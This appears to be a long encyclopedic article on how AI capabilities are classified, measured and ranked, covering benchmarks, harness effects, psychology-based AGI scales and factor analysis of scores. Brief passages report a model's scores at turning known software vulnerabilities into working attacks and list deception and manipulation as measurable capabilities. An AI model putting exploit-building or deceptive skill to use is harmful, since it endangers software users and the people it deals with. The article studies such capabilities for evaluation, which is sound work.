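# Taxonomies and ranked inventories of AI capabilities

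## What is an AI capability, and what is an inventory of capabilities?

An AI capability is an AI system's ability to perform a class of tasks, such as counting the objects in pictures, proving theorems or finding security holes in software. Researchers, governments and AI developers draw up lists of capabilities to compare systems with one another and with people, and to decide which systems need safeguards. The lists differ considerably in length and content, partly because people cannot observe a capability directly and must infer it from answers to test questions.

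It can be hard to infer what a model can do from its test scores. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished research-level mathematics problems. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved six of the 48 problems then in the set, or 13%, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4* by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test. Two months after the announcement, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported how Astra and seven other models did on 2,876 questions about pictures, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. One picture showed a panda hidden in zigzag stripes, and in three tries Astra answered cat, cat and tiger. Another question asked how many rings had the same colour as a marked one. The answer was 106, and Astra gave 56, 78 and 121. Astra had the best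 result of the eight models on the counting questions, but it gave the right number at least once in three tries on only 27.5% of them.

When we say that Astra can do hard things but not easy ones, we mean hard and easy for people. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave elementary questions to human raters and to 18 models. People did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76% right) and best on vision (84%), while the models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on vision (83%). The two groups answered overlapping but different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Still, a list of capabilities that assumes the same order of difficulty for models as for people will mislead readers about what models can do.

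### Capability, performance and propensity

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, or items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Performance is the score a system gets on a particular set of items. A capability is the property of the system that explains such scores and predicts new ones. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, add that a capability is monotonic, which means that having more of it never makes success less likely. The standard formula for this comes from psychological testing:

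P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's level of the capability, b is the difficulty of the item, and a controls how sharply the chance of success falls as b rises above θ. When θ equals b, the chance of success is one half.

An average score is different from θ because it also depends on the mix of test items. Suppose a system counts small groups of objects correctly 95% of the time and large crowds 10% of the time. It scores 78% on a test with 80 pictures of small groups and 20 of crowds, but 27% on a test with 20 of small groups and 80 of crowds. The system is the same in both tests, and its capability is the way its success depends on the size of the group, which is also the same.

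Something similar happens with Astra's real scores. Kelly and colleagues' final test has 544 elementary items, more than half of them with an image, and Astra got 96.8% right on a single try. Individual human raters got 90.8% on the quarter of the items that they answered. On Su and colleagues' items, Astra got 65.6% with three tries. Both teams used models' failures to select items, but in different ways. Su and colleagues removed items that models had already mastered, while Kelly and colleagues kept items that at least one model from an older panel got wrong. Neither percentage measures Astra's "ability to see" or estimates how often it misreads an ordinary photograph.

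When the items in a test change, it can be unclear why the score changed. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and 39.0% on a new version that used only vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The company built the new version because it was concerned that the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities had affected the first score. That exposure may well explain the drop, but the newer cases may also be harder, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell.

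"Can do" can also mean either doing something once or doing it every time. Kelly and colleagues wrote each question in four variants and calculated the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right over four tries at each variant. For Astra this was 83.4%, while its chance of getting at least one of the 16 right was 100%. They conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying capability and instead fail to use it consistently. The 100% is weak support for that, since a system that could count the mugs in one picture out of four, and never in the other three, would also get at least one answer right. Their breakdown of the failures is better support. When one of the top 12 models got anything wrong in a set of four variants, it usually made mistakes on only one variant and solved the other three on every try.

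A propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A system that is too cautious takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, and both choose wrongly even if they can do the arithmetic. The capability formula does not fit propensities, because too much of a propensity hurts as well as too little. The researchers instead multiply a curve that rises at a lower limit by one that falls at an upper limit, so success is likely between the two limits. If the upper limit is moved to infinity, the result is the ordinary capability formula.

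The distinction between capability and propensity matters for safety because a system that can manipulate people may seldom do so, and a test of one is weak evidence about the other. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites the European Union's AI Code of Practice as one of several sources that call for attention to propensities. Most inventories in use, however, list only capabilities.

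### Is the model being tested, or the system?

People rarely use a model on its own. Products wrap it in software, often called a harness, that supplies instructions, tools and a way to keep notes. Changing the harness can affect a score more than changing the model.

The clearest numbers are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran Astra in two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations.

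| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model is the same in every cell. OpenAI reports the 99.9% in its announcement and describes the harness in a footnote. ARC Prize now publishes both columns, one to compare models under identical minimal conditions and the other to show how well a model does with the equipment its maker designed for it. It also tried a third set-up in which Astra could write and run code, and the model wrote its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the people who set its human baseline had no code interpreter.

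*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with human cognition, favours testing the whole system rather than the model alone. Developers often do not disclose the system's components, the components may be hard to separate cleanly, and results for an isolated model would not describe what people use. The paper acknowledges two drawbacks. The model gets credit for what its harness does, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Some tests also stop measuring what they were designed to measure. For example, a system that can search the internet will do well on a test of historical memory without remembering any history.

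Their argument seems right for anyone deciding whether to deploy a product. The minimal harness is more informative for someone who wants to know what a new round of training achieved. Either way, an entry that gives a model's name and score but not the tools it used is incomplete.

### Taxonomy, inventory, profile and index

These four words get mixed up, and they name things that do different jobs.

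A capability taxonomy divides capabilities into named kinds, often in a hierarchy. Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy has ten broad faculties at the top, including perception, memory and reasoning. Perception includes visual perception, which includes "high-level" visual perception, which in turn includes visual counting. The taxonomy classifies counting but doesn't measure how well any system counts.

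A capability inventory gives each named capability a definition, a measure, a level or a rank. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) has 18 dimensions, each with a written scale from 0 (the test item does not require that dimension at all) to 5 and above.

A capability profile lists one system's level on each of several capabilities. In a toy example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four capabilities and faces a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. Comparing the two shows that the system will probably fail because of the second capability, where it has level 2 and the task needs level 4. Burnell and colleagues would instead measure each faculty by the percentage of a representative sample of adults that the system outperforms.

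A capability index reduces each system's results to one number. OpenAI's announcement includes an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, on which Astra scores 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. The order reverses on FrontierMath Tier 4, where Astra scores 97.6% and Fable scores 87.8%. An index has to weight its components, and sometimes the weights are accidental. In HumanSightBench, text reading and structured images such as charts make up 70.9% of the items, so the overall score mostly reflects those two categories, and a model could get much better at counting without raising its overall score much.

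### Where the entries come from

Authors of these lists have drawn on five kinds of source, and the source largely decides what an entry looks like.

- **Human psychology.** Researchers take over abilities that psychologists have already named and studied in people, as Burnell and colleagues do with visual counting, the ability to tell how many objects are in a scene.
- **Correlations among test scores.** Analysts look for tests on which the same models do well or badly together, infer an unobserved factor behind them, and give it a name such as "reasoning" after seeing which tests depend on it.
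- **Rubrics applied to tasks.** Annotators, human or AI, rate what each item demands: in the scheme of Zhou and colleagues, a syllogism about overlapping groups might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.
- **Occupational data.** Here the starting point is a description of human work, and an entry might record that handling customer complaints requires social understanding. Tolan and colleagues, on whose rubric Zhou and colleagues built, marked which capabilities were needed for tasks from worker surveys and occupational databases.
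- **Threat models.** The list-maker begins with a way that large-scale harm could come about and asks what a system would have to be able to do. OpenAI's framework has a cybersecurity category, and the company judged that Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software, had reached the "Critical" threshold in it.

The same ability can appear on several of these lists but be classified differently. For example, finding a software flaw counts as reasoning on a psychological list, as part of a job on an occupational list, and as a hazard on a list based on threat models.

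Most lists also present their entries as the important capabilities, either explicitly or by leaving others out. A capability can be important in at least four senses: a system's level of it predicts the system's results elsewhere, improving it raises performance, it widens the range of tasks the system can do, or it raises the risk of harm. A capability can be important in one of these senses and barely important in another.

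### The case for a theory of capability

Inferring a capability from scores requires assumptions, and some researchers want evaluators to write them down. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, start from an older kind of AI, a program that detects a rare disease. People agree that a good one catches the disease when it is there and does not raise false alarms, and the right measures follow from that. General-purpose models have no such agreed job, so evaluators average scores over a broad benchmark and call the result capability.

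Jo and Wilson point out that averaging scores relies on a theory. Classical test theory, from the early twentieth century, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. It assumes that the errors are unrelated to ability and cancel out over many questions, and a plain average treats every question as equally informative. Other theories lead to different interpretations of the same answers. If the formula with θ and b is extended to let questions differ in how well they separate strong systems from weak ones, two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates. Under a skills-based theory, the sum 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction, and a wrong answer may mean that the test-taker lacks at least one of these skills, or has both and slipped.

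Their sharper complaint is that AI errors are not random. Scores shift systematically with the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding conversation. An evaluator can hope that the effects of wording average out to zero, but most benchmarks contain a single wording of each question, so there is nothing to average. The four-variant design of Kelly and colleagues bears on this. Original questions and variants turned out about equally hard for the top 12 models, which is reassuring about averages. But a model's failure on one variant only weakly predicted failure on its siblings, which is bad news for anyone reading a capability off a handful of items. (The variants often changed the picture and the answer too, so this is a rougher test than pure rewording.)

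*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) calls for a formal theory of measurement for AI, like those behind length and mass. Its premise is that what counts as a capability depends on the measuring operations and scales people choose. The theory would draw partly on the representational theory of measurement, in which a number is meaningful only if it reflects a real relation among the things measured, in this case "is at least as capable as". The paper offers a research programme rather than a finished scale, but this requirement already limits how existing scores can be combined. In HumanSightBench, Astra beats Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max on fine-grained discrimination, 83.4% to 61.9%, but loses to it on reading text, 58.0% to 62.7%. Until somebody decides how much weight to give each skill, there is no fact about which model sees better for a single number to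 represent.

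## Can human psychology supply the list?

Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century, and the theory behind most modern intelligence tests is a long, ordered list of those abilities. If that list also fits machines, AI researchers can use it instead of inventing their own, along with existing tests that have human scores for comparison. Two teams have recently built inventories from human psychology, and their lists are rather different.

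### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

CHC theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). Each broad ability covers several narrow ones. Fluid reasoning, for instance, includes induction (working out a rule from examples).

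The evidence comes mainly from factor analysis. Researchers give many tests to a large group of people and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests are correlated. Suppose people who know many words also tend to know many historical facts, and people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads also tend to be good at mazes. If the correlation between words and mazes is weaker, the simplest explanation is that the tests draw on two abilities, one verbal and one spatial. In people, even the weaker correlations are usually positive, and general intelligence is the factor that accounts for them.

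*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. It reports that by the 2000s the designers of almost all major clinical intelligence tests had revised them to follow CHC, whether or not they said so. Some psychologists dispute the theory, but no rival has influenced testing as much.

Factor analysis finds the ways in which people differ. An ability that everyone in the sample has to the same degree produces no correlations, so the analysis misses it. For example, nearly every adult can tell a panda from a cat in a clear photograph, so a test of that would reveal nothing about how adults differ, but AI models may differ on it a lot.

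### How GPT-5 got 57%

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. To make it measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. They adapt ten broad abilities from CHC, divide each into narrower ones, and score each of the ten out of 10, so a system with a total of 100 points counts as an AGI.

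Some of the tests come from psychologists. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. The only feedback is "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning. A system that makes fewer than 15 errors earns the one point available for "adaptation". Induction is worth four points and is tested with Raven's Progressive Matrices, which are grids of patterns with a piece missing. The researchers keep private sets of these puzzles in both pictures and words. For each format, a system gets no points below the human median, one point between the median and the 90th percentile, and two points above that.

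Other tests come from schools. A top mark on the American Advanced Placement exams in one science earns one point, and top marks in two or more sciences earn two. Most of the rest are existing AI benchmarks with pass marks, such as 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Many abilities have only sample questions, so the evaluator has to judge whether the system can do that kind of task. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately describe a collection of tasks rather than a fixed dataset, so that evaluators can use the best tests available at the time and rephrase questions that a model may have memorised. They accept that two careful graders could therefore arrive at different totals.

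These are the results for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
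| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The totals are plain sums. GPT-5 scored 57% to GPT-4's 27%, and 12 of those 30 extra points come from tasks with pictures or sound: four in visual processing, six in auditory processing and two in working memory. GPT-4 got zero on all of these because the version tested could not take in pictures or sound. So a good part of the gain reflects new kinds of input and output rather than better thinking.

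The researchers stress GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage more than any other result. The sample tasks include recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation and applying a formatting rule that the user explained earlier in the week. They regard this deficit as perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI, because a system that cannot keep what it learns has to start again in every conversation.

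The scale also has a ceiling. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics for reaching roughly the level of an undergraduate, so GPT-6 Astra's success on research-level problems could not earn it a higher score. The ceiling is reasonable in a test of whether a system lacks any human ability, but it makes the total a poor measure of how powerful the system is.

### What the weights assume

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons for the equal weights. One is breadth. The other is that AI systems may differ from people, in whom fluid reasoning strongly predicts results on other mental tests. That would be a reason to give reasoning more weight, but the researchers do not assume the same pattern holds for AI systems. They therefore give reasoning the same 10 points as every other ability and treat Raven's matrices only as a measure of abstract reasoning.

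This seems right, but it means they have borrowed the names of the abilities from CHC without the correlations that were the evidence for them. The human theory also does not determine how many points each ability deserves. Planning is worth one point, the same as musical judgement and the ability to spot letters in words, and different weights would give different totals. And some entries have no obvious origin in CHC. The researchers match deduction and induction to named CHC abilities but name no counterpart for planning, adaptation or theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and want).

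The paper recommends publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total, because a system with no long-term memory at all could score 90% and still be badly impaired.

### Are the scores out of date?

Probably, though nobody seems to have replaced them. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website.

Results on related tests hint at how models have changed since GPT-5, which got two of the four points for induction and none for adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues relate their induction task to ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge, and their adaptation task to its interactive version, ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal 2026) reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with special equipment from its maker. In the annual contest on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of visual puzzles,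 the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Points aren't awarded for these tests, so the results don't give a new total, but it would be surprising if a current model still got two out of five.

Even the earlier score of zero for adaptation is open to question. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5, on its own version of the card-sorting test. The models did better on this than on the paper's other two psychological tests, and several reached the range of the human participants. The two teams used different versions of the test and scored them differently, and because only one point is at stake, the result depends on where the pass mark is set.

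Progress on visual processing is harder to guess. One of its sample tasks is counting the people in a photograph, and Astra still gets most of the counting questions in HumanSightBench wrong.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had already proposed a way to describe progress. It treated intelligence as a matter of degree along several dimensions, required a system to be both highly capable and highly general, and defined its levels by human percentiles. Burnell and colleagues keep that approach and add a list of what to test.

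Their evidence is broader than CHC's and includes laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients, who sometimes lose one ability and keep another. For instance, some people with amnesia can learn a new skill by practice but cannot learn new facts. This suggests that the two kinds of learning are separate in humans, even if healthy people who are good at one are usually good at the other.

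The list begins with eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, which include planning, suppressing habits and switching between tasks

Burnell and colleagues add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which each draw on several of the basic ones. Solving a problem, for example, can require perceiving it correctly, remembering something relevant, planning the steps and carrying them out. A system might do well at each of these separately and still fail to combine them. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

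They propose to measure this in three stages. Evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Then a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators put the system's percentiles among these people on the ten faculties side by side.

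Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three invented systems rather than real ones, partly because the tests do not exist yet. They consider existing benchmarks good for some areas, such as problem solving and world knowledge, but see large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also public, so models may have been trained on the answers.

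### The competition to fill the gaps

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, to build such tests. It offered $200,000 in prizes and had five tracks, one for each of the four gaps and one for executive functions.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, a winning entry in the executive functions track. Turn Bench is a set of simple games in which something changes halfway through. In the farming games, the player can gather resources by hand each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Then the goal shifts, and the player may need a new plan. In one game, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, added "I must finish what I started",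 and kept building.

The battle games involve creatures whose strengths against one another are hidden. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn, then spent about ten turns testing its other creatures to confirm that they were worse. By the time it settled on that match-up, the strengths had reversed, and it did not explore again. Five human testers found the games trivial.

The games show failures that a person would recognise as failures of planning or flexibility, but they fall well short of the framework's own requirements. Five testers are not a representative sample, and the Qwen failure mixes at least two abilities, since the winner attributes it to both poor working memory and poor flexibility. The winner also doubts that the results carry over to real work. Psychologists have decades of evidence connecting people's test scores with success in their jobs, but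 there is very little such evidence for language models.

One idea the winner considered for metacognition was to infer a model's confidence from the bets it accepts. This reveals more than asking the model how confident it is, because the number it gives may have no influence on what it does. Suppose a model can decline a question, or answer it and win $1 if it is right and lose $4 if it is wrong. Answering makes money on average only when the chance of being right is above 80%, so a model that answers is acting as if it is at least that confident. The inference works only if the model is indifferent to risk. A cautious model would decline more often and look less sure of itself than it is, so its score would reflect a propensity as well as a capability.

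Other entries took different approaches. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one in the same track that tested planning with a work-shift scheduling task. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* relays a complaint that one grand prize went to "blatant AI slop", but the account is second-hand, on a company blog. So far the competition has produced some inventive tests, but no set of scores that would fill in the missing parts of a real system's profile.

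### The two lists side by side

Both lists have ten entries, which makes them look more alike than they are.

| Hendrycks and colleagues | Where Burnell and colleagues put it |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory, which also includes specialist knowledge such as law and medicine |
| Reading and writing | Split between perception and generation |
| Mathematics | Split between reasoning and problem solving |
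| On-the-spot reasoning | Split among reasoning, problem solving, executive functions and social cognition |
| Working memory | Executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Mostly memory; producing many different ideas belongs to executive functions |
| Visual processing | Perception and problem solving; making images is not on the list |
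| Auditory processing | Perception and generation |
| Speed | Not a faculty; to be measured separately for every task |
| No separate entry | Attention |
| No separate entry | Metacognition |

Some of the differences between the two lists are only in how they group abilities. Whether planning counts as reasoning or as an executive function hardly matters, as long as someone tests it. But grouping affects the total score when every heading has the same weight. Mathematics, for example, is a tenth of the score on one list and a small part of two faculties on the other.

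The lists also differ in what they include. Hendrycks and colleagues give three points for generating images and videos. Burnell and colleagues mention image generation as something AI systems can do and humans cannot, but leave it out for now. Burnell and colleagues include negotiation, persuasion and deception under social cognition, and note that the last two could count as harmful. Hendrycks and colleagues have no heading for social skills and spread them across common sense, face recognition and theory of mind.

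The largest disagreement is over workarounds for missing long-term memory. Many AI products put a great deal of old text into the model's input or search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they give a false impression of generality. They argue that long inputs are expensive and can't hold weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues judge how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. A model with an excellent workaround could therefore have a good memory on DeepMind's list and a poor one by the standards of Hendrycks and colleagues.

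It seems better to side with DeepMind here and rely on tests. A three-week test will show whether a notebook fails after three weeks, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see what the user is missing.

So human psychology was a source of many candidates for both lists, but the two teams decided for their own reasons which to include and how to group them.

### Which humans?

A comparison with people also depends on who is in the sample. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They chose this group because real tasks often require knowledge learned in school, and because a narrower sample would miss much of the human range.

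Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, but they draw their pass marks from several groups. A top mark on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile of test-takers, who have already chosen a demanding course. Full marks for induction require the 90th percentile, which most well-educated adults do not reach. The researchers say that 100% describes someone who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree is not enough. A system could therefore match a typical graduate on every item and still fall well short of "AGI".

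DeepMind's percentiles can mislead in a similar way. Few people are above the median on all ten faculties, so a system that is would be less average than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The faculties are positively correlated, so the share is higher, but it is still well below half.

Human scores depend on the test conditions as much as on who takes the test. Haznitrama and colleagues used a game called Spatial Working Memory, in which the player opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens and loses marks for avoidable errors, such as reopening a box known to be empty. Models received a written history of their earlier moves. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 without such a history and 0.98 with it. A model that scores 0.95 therefore does better than the average person without the history but worse than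 the average person with it, and only the second comparison gives both the same information.

Eleven people are also too few for fine comparisons. A system truly at the 90th percentile has about a 31% chance of beating all eleven (0.9^11), so it could easily look superhuman. DeepMind's percentiles would mean little without the large sample it demands, though testing that many people is expensive.

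### Does a human list fit a machine?

One objection to both lists is that machines' abilities may not group together the way people's do. "Working memory" is a useful label for humans because someone who does well on one test of it usually does well on others, but this may not be true of a language model.

Experiments by Haznitrama and colleagues give the objection some support. In the box game, people had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, and improved when they could look it up. Several models scored close to zero on the hard picture version even though the whole history was available to them. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the pictures, although the text added no new information about the state of the game. Stronger models failed mostly by losing track of the game, while weaker ones more often named boxes that did not exist or gave unreadable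 answers. It would be misleading to attribute all these failures to poor working memory.

Models did better on Raven's matrices when the puzzles were in text than in pictures. People did the reverse, solving 81% of the picture puzzles but only 43% to 44% of the text ones. (This comparison is rough, because the picture result comes from an earlier experiment and the text result from nine people per format.) Which model was better at "fluid reasoning" also depended on the form of the answer. When the models chose among eight answers to the text puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% and GPT-5 scored 54%. When they had to write the answer themselves, Claude fell to 38.5% and GPT-5 rose to 60.5%.

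Burnell and colleagues anticipate this objection, and think that some parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI and that AI systems probably have abilities with no human equivalent. They have already added one such ability to the list, the direct perception of text. A language model receives text as coded fragments, so it doesn't have to see or hear it. They defend the list as a practical starting point that describes what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so.

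This reply is good enough for one purpose, which is judging whether a system can do everything that people can do. That requires a list of what people can do, and the system's inner workings don't matter. A system that cannot remember yesterday's conversation lacks something that people have, whether or not memory is a separate component of the system.

The reply is weaker when someone uses a few tests to draw conclusions about a whole faculty. Nobody can test every kind of planning, so evaluators test a few kinds and assume, based on human data, that skill at those comes with skill at the others. Burnell and colleagues recommend many tasks in different formats, which would expose cases like the one with the answer sheet. They also accept that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real use.

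They also depart from "what, not how" in places. They say that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, which is a condition on how a system gets its answers. They include generating thoughts, which they admit may be impossible to evaluate from outside. They define attention as directing limited mental resources, so a system with ample resources might never be distracted and yet have no attention in this sense.

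Human psychology can therefore supply a good checklist of things to test, but its groupings are only guesses for AI models. Psychologists arrived at the groupings by giving many people the same tests and seeing which scores rose and fell together, and researchers can check them by doing the same with many models.

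## How many separate capabilities do benchmark scores reveal?

Since 2023, several teams have applied factor analysis to AI models' benchmark results. They agree that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, but they find anywhere from one to eight separate factors. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of models, tests and statistical rules, so none of these counts is the definitive number of AI capabilities.

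### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Analysts rescale every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that easy and hard tests count equally. Then they calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. The correlation is 1 if the two tests separate the models in exactly the same way, and 0 if a model's score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other.

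Suppose that three tests all correlate with one another at 0.7:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

The next step is to find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most across the models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would exaggerate the differences. Equal weights work best here, and the variance of the sum is (3 + 6 × 0.7) / 3 = 2.4. This variance is called the first eigenvalue of the correlation table. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance of any sum that is uncorrelated with the first. The difference between A and B is one such sum, with a variance of (2 − 2 × 0.7) / 2 = 0.3, and the third eigenvalue is also 0.3. Eigenvalues always add up to the number of tests, because each test contributes a variance of 1. Here a single sum accounts for 2.4 of the 3, which suggests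 that one factor lies behind all three tests.

Another example has four tests, in history, law, algebra and geometry. History and law correlate at 0.8, as do algebra and geometry, but each humanities test correlates with each mathematics test at only 0.2. The equally weighted sum has a variance of 2.2, the sum that adds history and law and subtracts algebra and geometry has a variance of 1.4, and the last two eigenvalues are 0.2 each. The scores therefore reveal two factors, because some models are better than others overall, and some are also better at the humanities than their mathematics scores would suggest.

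### Factors and components

Factor analysis goes a step further than these sums. It assumes that each score has a shared part and a part peculiar to the test:

score = loading × factor + remainder

The remainder includes luck, scoring errors and any skill that only this test requires. If the tests share only one factor, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. In the first example, each loading must be √0.7, or about 0.84. Squaring the loading gives 0.7, the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for.

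Principal component analysis (PCA) only computes the weighted sums. Its first component in this example accounts for 2.4 / 3, or 80%, of the variance, while the factor accounts for 70%. The extra ten percentage points come from the remainders, which are part of the scores and so are included in any sum of them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that PCA in effect assumes that tests have no errors of their own, such as those caused by odd phrasing or a strict answer format. PCA is a good way to compress a table of scores, but factor analysis is better suited to claims about what the tests have in common. In practice, people often use the two interchangeably.

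### Rotation can hide a general factor

With two or more factors, many sets of loadings fit the correlations equally well. Here are two for the second example:

| Test | General | Humanities versus maths | Humanities | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Law | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Algebra | 0.71 | −0.55 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Geometry | 0.71 | −0.55 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

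The first two columns show a general factor and a contrast, while the last two show a humanities ability and a mathematical ability, with no general factor. Both pairs of columns reproduce the correlations. For history and algebra, the first pair gives 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.55 × 0.55 and the second gives 0.89 × 0.11 + 0.11 × 0.89, which both round to 0.2.

Analysts call the move from one version to another a rotation. They usually prefer a version in which each test loads heavily on only a few factors, because its factors are easier to name. The most common method, varimax, keeps the factors uncorrelated. Other methods let them correlate, and here would give a humanities factor and a maths factor with a correlation of 0.25.

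A list of eight abilities with no general factor isn't evidence against one, because the analyst may have chosen a rotation that spreads the general factor across the eight.

### How many factors to keep

Real eigenvalues rarely fall into two neat groups, so analysts need a rule for how many factors to keep. Under Kaiser's rule, they keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, reasoning that a factor should account for more variance than a single test does. They can also plot the eigenvalues in descending order on a "scree plot" and keep the factors before the curve levels off. In parallel analysis, they generate many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table, and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue from the random tables.

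Given a reasonable number of models, all three rules give one factor in the first example and two in the second. They give different answers on real data because even random columns correlate a little by chance. In a table of random numbers for 60 models and 44 tests, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would be above 1, and the largest would be a little over 3. In a real table of that size, an eighth factor with an eigenvalue of 1.2 would pass Kaiser's rule but fail parallel analysis, which would require about 1.9.

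Chance correlations shrink as the number of models grows, so parallel analysis of a large sample can retain quite small factors. Kearns had the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of varied reasoning puzzles. In a table of that size, the largest eigenvalue from random data is only about 1.1, and parallel analysis retained five factors. But the first eigenvalue of the real data was 11.7 out of 19, and one of the five factors accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. Someone looking at the scree plot could reasonably have kept only one factor.

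### The first two studies

The first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language tests. Variants of GPT-3 were still among the leading models at the time. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers used the Hull method, which weighs a solution's fit against its complexity, to choose the number of factors. It gave three, which together accounted for 82% of the variance. They named the factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning, after the tasks that loaded most heavily on each.

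The three-factor solution fit poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the conventional minimum. Burnell and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the small sample, and a second method that works better with small samples also produced three factors.

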